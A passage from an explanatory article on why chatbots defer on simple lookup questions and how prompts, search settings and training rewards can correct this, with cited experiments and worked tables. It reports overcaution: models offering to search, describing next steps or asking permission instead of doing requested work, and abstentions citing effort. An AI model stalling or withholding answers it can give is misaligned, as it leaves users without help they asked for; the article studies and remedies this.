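Saving money could therefore explain why a chatbot offers to search instead of searching. It does not explain well why a chatbot would offer an answer that the model already knows instead of giving it. It could better explain why a chatbot points the user to a website, since the pointer takes 40 tokens and the user may not come back. But the 60 tokens saved on a list are worth a fraction of the cost of a single search, and a company that wanted that saving would risk losing subscribers.

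The documents give the theory little support. OpenAI and Anthropic both cited speed when they explained why they reduced thinking effort in early 2026. In its prompts, Anthropic says the reason for short replies is to avoid overwhelming the person. All of these changes also save money, so cost could still have been an unstated motive.

The leaked 2026 instructions are more direct evidence against a cost motive. If they are genuine, Anthropic told Claude to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, even one it could answer confidently from memory. By the figures above, searching makes a reply about ten times as expensive. The 2025 instructions fit a cost motive better because they had Claude wait for the user to ask before searching, but they still required it to answer first. Neither the published nor the leaked Claude prompts contain an instruction to withhold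 an answer because it would cost too much.

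## How to correct it, and what each correction costs

The right correction depends on what the test found, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

| Test result | Change to try | Who can make it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search is off and the fact is too new for the model | Turn search on | User or developer | Delay, sometimes a bad source |
| Search is on, but the model defers without searching | Require a search or raise the reasoning effort | Developer | Needless searches, delay |
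| The model searches, then gives no answer | Improve the queries and sources | Developer | More searches per question |
| Deferrals stop without the system prompt | Rewrite the instruction responsible | Developer or chatbot company | Lost caution where the instruction was right |
| Deferrals continue without the system prompt | Ask for an answer first, or change the training reward | User, developer or laboratory | More wrong answers |
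| The model defers only on long lists | Split the list | User | More turns, possible inconsistencies |

### What a user can do

Users can't usually run the test, but they can try the easiest changes first, such as checking whether web search is on. In Claude's system prompt, Anthropic lists web search among the features that people can turn on in a conversation or in the settings. Searching takes longer, and a reply based on an outdated page may look more reliable than it is.

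The wording of the request can matter too. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that if someone asks Claude "can you suggest some changes", it will sometimes suggest changes when the person wanted it to make them. That example is about code, but "Can you find the ten largest ports?" has the same form. "List the ten largest container ports" leaves less room for the model to offer to make the list instead of giving it. OpenAI similarly recommends that ordinary users start with the desired result and leave ChatGPT room to search, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*.

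If the chatbot still defers, the user can ask for its best answer along with the date and source, for example:

> List the ten largest container ports for the latest full year you have figures for. State the year and the source, and mark any item you are unsure of.

The year makes an older list usable, and the marks show which items to check first. The source is useful mainly when search is on, because without search the model may name a publication that never printed the figure.

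Pressing a model to answer produces more wrong answers, especially about obscure facts. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess on SimpleQA, it gave nearly ten extra wrong answers for every extra right one. Those questions were unusually hard, so the ratio should be much better for questions about a well-known ranking.

Asking again in a new conversation can also work. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested this with a small model trained to say "I don't know" when a logic puzzle was too risky to answer. On the first attempt, the model solved 77.5% of the puzzles and abstained on 19.5%. When a program repeated each puzzle until the model gave an answer, up to 64 times, it solved 92.5% and abstained on 0.5%. Wrong or unreadable replies rose from 3% to 7%, so about four in five of the recovered answers were right. Logic puzzles allow a new line of reasoning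 on each attempt, so repetition may help less with a fact that the model either has or hasn't learned.

The user can ask for a long list 20 items at a time, but this makes sense only if length is the problem. A ranking of ten ports is too short to need it. The parts may overlap, leave gaps or come from different years, so each request should repeat the period and the counting rule.

### Tips, threats and emotional appeals

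Users also recommend offering the chatbot money, threatening it or pleading with it. These methods are hard to judge from experience because a second attempt often succeeds without them.

*The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) has a better design. The researchers added one sentence to the end of a prompt, either offering a tip of $1, $10, $100 or $1,000 for a perfect response or saying "I won't tip by the way". The no-tip version helps separate the effect of offering a tip from that of mentioning one. They set the temperature to 0 to limit random variation. The experiment measured general performance, using GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in December 2023, so it can't show whether tips reduce deferrals in current chatbots. But a tester could add the same sentences to a set of lookup questions.

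More recently, Mohamadi and colleagues tested a penalty in points, which could count as a threat. They told 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose up to 100. No model abstained on any of the 1,273 medical questions, whatever the penalty. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100 points, and DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%.

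A warning about errors therefore either had no effect or made the models abstain more, which doesn't help a user who wants an answer. An emotional appeal such as "my job depends on this figure" also makes an error more serious, so it could increase abstention too, although this experiment didn't test one. Users are better off asking directly for a best guess, which made GPT-5-mini answer almost every question.

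### Getting the model to search

If a model defers without searching, a developer can make a search compulsory. Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, written for the Claude 4 generation, describes a setting called tool_choice, which lets the model answer without a tool when set to "auto" and requires it to use one when set to "any" or "tool". A developer using a newer model should check that it still accepts the setting.

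A compulsory search doesn't guarantee an answer, because the model may still return a list of links. It also makes the model search for facts it already knows, which takes time and, as in Kale's test, sometimes spoils a correct answer. A developer can limit the waste by requiring a search only for questions about things that change, such as prices, officeholders and yearly rankings.

Raising the reasoning effort is a gentler change. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that at low effort, Fable 5.1 is less likely than its predecessor to search and more likely to answer from memory. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes a "tendency to favor reasoning over tool calls", which it says produces better results in most cases, and reports substantially more tool use at the high and xhigh effort settings. Anthropic publishes no figures for the effect of effort on either model.

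Anthropic recommends low effort for short tasks where speed matters, which describes most lookup questions, but Fable 5.1 searches least at low effort. Searching too little would usually produce an outdated answer rather than a deferral, so raising the effort should reduce deferrals only if the model defers because it hasn't searched.

More effort uses more tokens and takes longer. Anthropic suggests raising it only for the turns that need it. Turning on "thinking", the reasoning a model produces before it replies, may also help. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 is less likely to use tools, including search, when thinking is off, so developers who leave it off should add an explicit instruction to search.

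Such an instruction should name the situations that call for a search. Anthropic suggests telling the model to search for a name before answering if it doesn't confidently recognise the name or if the name belongs to a fast-moving field. The model should do this even when it has some background knowledge, because partial knowledge can make an outdated answer sound authoritative. A developer could extend this rule to rankings and yearly figures.

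Broader instructions tend to make models search more than they need to. Anthropic warns that "If in doubt, use [tool]" makes models call tools too often, and that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may overreact to emphatic wording written for earlier models. The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications* reports that GPT-5 got better at choosing between its own knowledge and tools after developers cut back instructions to be extra thorough.

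Searching also makes people wait. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* notes that the model may reason or prepare tool calls before showing any text, and suggests starting longer tasks with a short message that states the first step. This makes the wait feel shorter without reducing it. A tester should grade the final reply rather than this message, because "I'll look up the latest ranking" on its own would look like a deferral.

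### Telling the model to answer first

Some replies end with an offer to do what the user has already asked for. Anthropic reports that on complex tasks Fable 5.1 sometimes describes the next step instead of taking it, or asks permission for work the user has already requested. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask the user a question, and may stop when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. Both companies are describing long tasks, but an offer to search for the port ranking also makes the user reply before getting an answer.

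The remedies Anthropic and OpenAI suggest need some adaptation for lookup questions. Anthropic's wording begins with a sentence saying that nobody is watching and nobody can answer the model's questions. Anthropic says this sentence produces much of the effect, but it would be false in a chat. Anthropic also warns that the wording can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. OpenAI's wording includes a ban on unsolicited warnings and disclaimers about hypothetical risks. In a lookup product, that could remove a note that a ranking is from last year or a warning about a child's medicine.

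Before adding an instruction, the developer should look for existing ones that cause the problem. OpenAI notes that "Be concise" can make GPT-5.6's replies too brief and that repeating "ask first" can make the model ask for approval unnecessarily. If the test shows that one sentence in the system prompt causes most of the deferrals, deleting or narrowing it is safer than adding a second sentence that contradicts it.

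If an instruction is still necessary, it could read:

> When someone asks for a fact, list or ranking, give the answer first and state the period it covers. If it may have changed since your training and you can search, search before you reply. If you cannot search, give the latest answer you know and add one sentence about what may have changed. If you have no real basis for an answer, say so and name a good source. Where a small error could cause serious harm, as with a medicine dose, use an official source or give no figure.

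The first sentence covers single facts as well as lists because Anthropic says Opus 4.8 takes instructions literally and doesn't extend them from one item to another. An instruction about port rankings might have no effect on a question about airports. The sentence also states what the model should do, which Anthropic finds more effective than stating what it shouldn't. An older ranking is still correct if the model states the period it covers, although it answers a slightly different question.

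The second sentence has the model search instead of offering to. It applies only to facts that may have changed, so the model can still name a country's first president from memory. A model may misjudge what has changed, and then either search needlessly or give an outdated answer.

The third sentence applies when search is off. It limits the caveat to one sentence and puts it after the answer, so that the caveat can't replace the answer. This is close to OpenAI's advice for short replies from GPT-5.6, which is to start with the conclusion and keep any caveat that matters.

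The last two sentences cover cases where the model should still defer. Without the fourth, the model might invent a minor port's 1994 volume to comply with the first. "No real basis" sets a low bar for answering, so a company more worried about errors could ask for reasonable confidence instead. The fifth covers facts that the model probably knows but could cause serious harm by getting wrong.

Models may follow instructions to answer more readily than instructions to hold back. The order to guess worked on GPT-5-mini, while the threat of losing 100 points rarely made models abstain. This comparison is rough because the models and questions differed. Nemotron's response to the instruction about insufficient evidence also showed that a specific rule can work better than a threat. Still, a developer who removes too much caution may find it hard to restore by adding another instruction.

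### Changing the training reward

If a model defers even without a system prompt, the company that trained it can change what training rewards. Mohamadi and colleagues tested a method called Reinforced Hesitation, which replaces right-or-wrong grading with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −k for a wrong answer (k is λ in the paper). The model writes eight replies to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

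Across the paper's whole set of logic puzzles, the model trained without a penalty got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, wrong answers fell to about 3% (the paper also puts them below 2%), and the model abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything. The paper also reports a larger fall in wrong answers, from 62.5% with no penalty to 4.7% with a penalty of 1, but this comes from repeated attempts at a single puzzle, and the paper doesn't give the abstention rate for it.

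The researchers repeated the experiment with competition mathematics and with medical multiple-choice questions. For the medical questions, the shares of correct answers and abstentions below are calculated from the published scores.

| Penalty | Maths: correct | Maths: abstained | Maths: wrong | Medicine: correct | Medicine: abstained | Medicine: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 50.1% | 0.0% | 49.9% |
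| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 31.9% | 46.2% | 21.9% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 15.9% | 78.9% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 6.3% | 92.8% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | under 1% | 99.6% | under 1% |

In mathematics, the first point of penalty reduced wrong answers by 5.2 percentage points and correct answers by 0.9 points. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 reduced wrong answers by only another 2.5 points, but reduced correct answers by 19 points.

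The medical questions are closer to lookup questions because most are short tests of recall. On these, a penalty of 1 cut wrong answers by 28 percentage points, but it also cut correct answers from 50% to 32%. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. A model that could recall a third of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would get 50% right, so up to 17 of the 50 points could be luck. The model was also very small, at 1.7 billion weights, and a larger one would recall more of the answers.

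To see how many correct answers were lost to abstention, the researchers gave the same questions to the model trained without a penalty. That model got 88.5% of all the mathematics problems right, but only 33.6% of those where the penalty-1 model abstained, so the abstentions were mostly on problems that the model would have got wrong. On the problems where the penalty-10 model abstained, the model trained without a penalty was right 75.2% of the time. Abstaining still scored better under that penalty, since answering would have earned 0.752 − 10 × 0.246, or about −1.7 points per problem. But many users would prefer an answer that is right three times in four to no answer, at least if it comes with a caveat.

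Some of the abstentions sounded like the laziness that users complain about. The researchers read 44 abstentions, and 59% mentioned effort or time, for example "This is taking too long." This is weak evidence that the model was avoiding work, because its training gave it another reason to mention time. The instructions told it to say "I don't know" if a puzzle seemed too complex or if it couldn't reach an answer within about 4,000 tokens, and replies that ran over the limit lost points. A model's explanation of its behavior also doesn't establish the cause.

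Reinforced Hesitation was designed to reduce wrong answers, so a laboratory whose model defers too often would adjust training in the opposite direction. It could lower the penalty for errors or stop rewarding polite referrals to a website. Either change lowers the confidence at which answering earns more reward than deferring, but also leads to more wrong answers. In the table, lowering the penalty from 5 to 1 would raise the share of wrong medical answers from 0.9% to 21.9%.

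A more precise change would be to deduct points for deferring on questions that the model can answer. Mohamadi and colleagues leave this to future work. With a penalty of 3 points for wrong answers, a model should normally answer when it is more than 75% sure. If it also lost 1 point for deferring on an answerable question, the threshold for such questions would fall to 50%. But the model isn't told which questions are answerable, and if it can't recognise them, it will guess more on the others too.

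The researchers also tested, on the mathematics problems, whether developers could use a single model and set the penalty in the prompt. Changing the stated penalty from 0 to 10 moved the abstention rate by only 8 points, compared with 34 points between separately trained models. For now, a company that wants different levels of caution may need to train several models.

### Training a model when to search

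A reward can also cover the decision to search. Suppose the model would be right with probability p from memory and q after a search, each search costs c points, and a wrong answer costs k. Searching pays when

(q − p)(1 + k) > c

With k = 1 and c = 0.2, a search is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. The model should answer from memory when asked about an old ranking that it would get right 95% of the time without searching and 97% of the time with a search. It should search for last month's ranking if that would raise its chance of a right answer from 10% to 70%.

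An offer to search has to score less than a search. In the second example, searching and answering earns 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.2 points on average. If raters give an offer 0.3, training will favour the offer even though a search would probably have found the ranking. A laboratory that wants models to search should therefore give no credit for an offer to search when the model has a working search tool.

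Extra searches can add few correct answers. By the *MetaRAG* figures, training only against under-search instead of only against over-search led to about 112 additional searches for each additional correct answer. Those questions required several steps, so simple questions about recent figures may need fewer extra searches for each additional correct answer. Before training a model to search more, a laboratory should check how often a forced search corrects the answer.

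### Checking the correction

Any of these changes can reduce deferrals by replacing them with wrong answers, so the tester has to count deferrals and wrong answers on the same questions before and after the change. In this invented example, a developer gives the answer-first instruction to the model from the earlier test, with search off.

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answerable questions: correct | 252 | 279 |
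| 300 answerable questions: deferred | 36 | 6 |
| 300 answerable questions: wrong | 12 | 15 |
| 100 unanswerable questions: deferred | 30 | 8 |
| 100 unanswerable questions: wrong | 70 | 92 |

The unwarranted deferral rate falls from 12% to 2%. Correct answers rise by 27, but wrong answers rise by 25, from 82 to 107. If a deferral is worth nothing to the user, the change is an improvement only when a wrong answer does less than about 1.08 times as much harm as a correct answer does good (27/25). If a deferral is worth 0.2 of a correct answer because it names a useful source, losing 52 deferrals removes as much value as 10.4 correct answers add, and the limit falls to about 0.66 (16.6/25).

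The tester should record how many of the wrong answers carry a caveat, since a dated, hedged figure misleads less than a confident one. McNemar's test works for wrong answers as well as for deferrals. If 30 questions changed to a wrong answer and 5 changed the other way, the statistic would be 25²/35, or 17.9, and the increase in wrong answers would be clearly significant.

The tester should count questions such as the child's dose separately. If the model starts to give doses from memory, the instruction has failed on those questions, even if the deferral rate looks much better. When the change involves search, the tester should also report the number of searches per question, the share of searches for facts the model already knew, and the time until the final answer.

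An instruction that has been rewritten several times may fit the questions used in the rewriting unusually well, so the developer should run the last comparison on new questions. Mohamadi and colleagues selected the versions of their mathematics models on the same problems they used for their published results, and they acknowledge that a separate set would have been cleaner.

The comparison also needs repeating when the model changes. Anthropic notes that the same effort setting doesn't produce the same amount of thinking in different models. An instruction that stopped one model from avoiding lookup questions may also make the next one guess or search too much.
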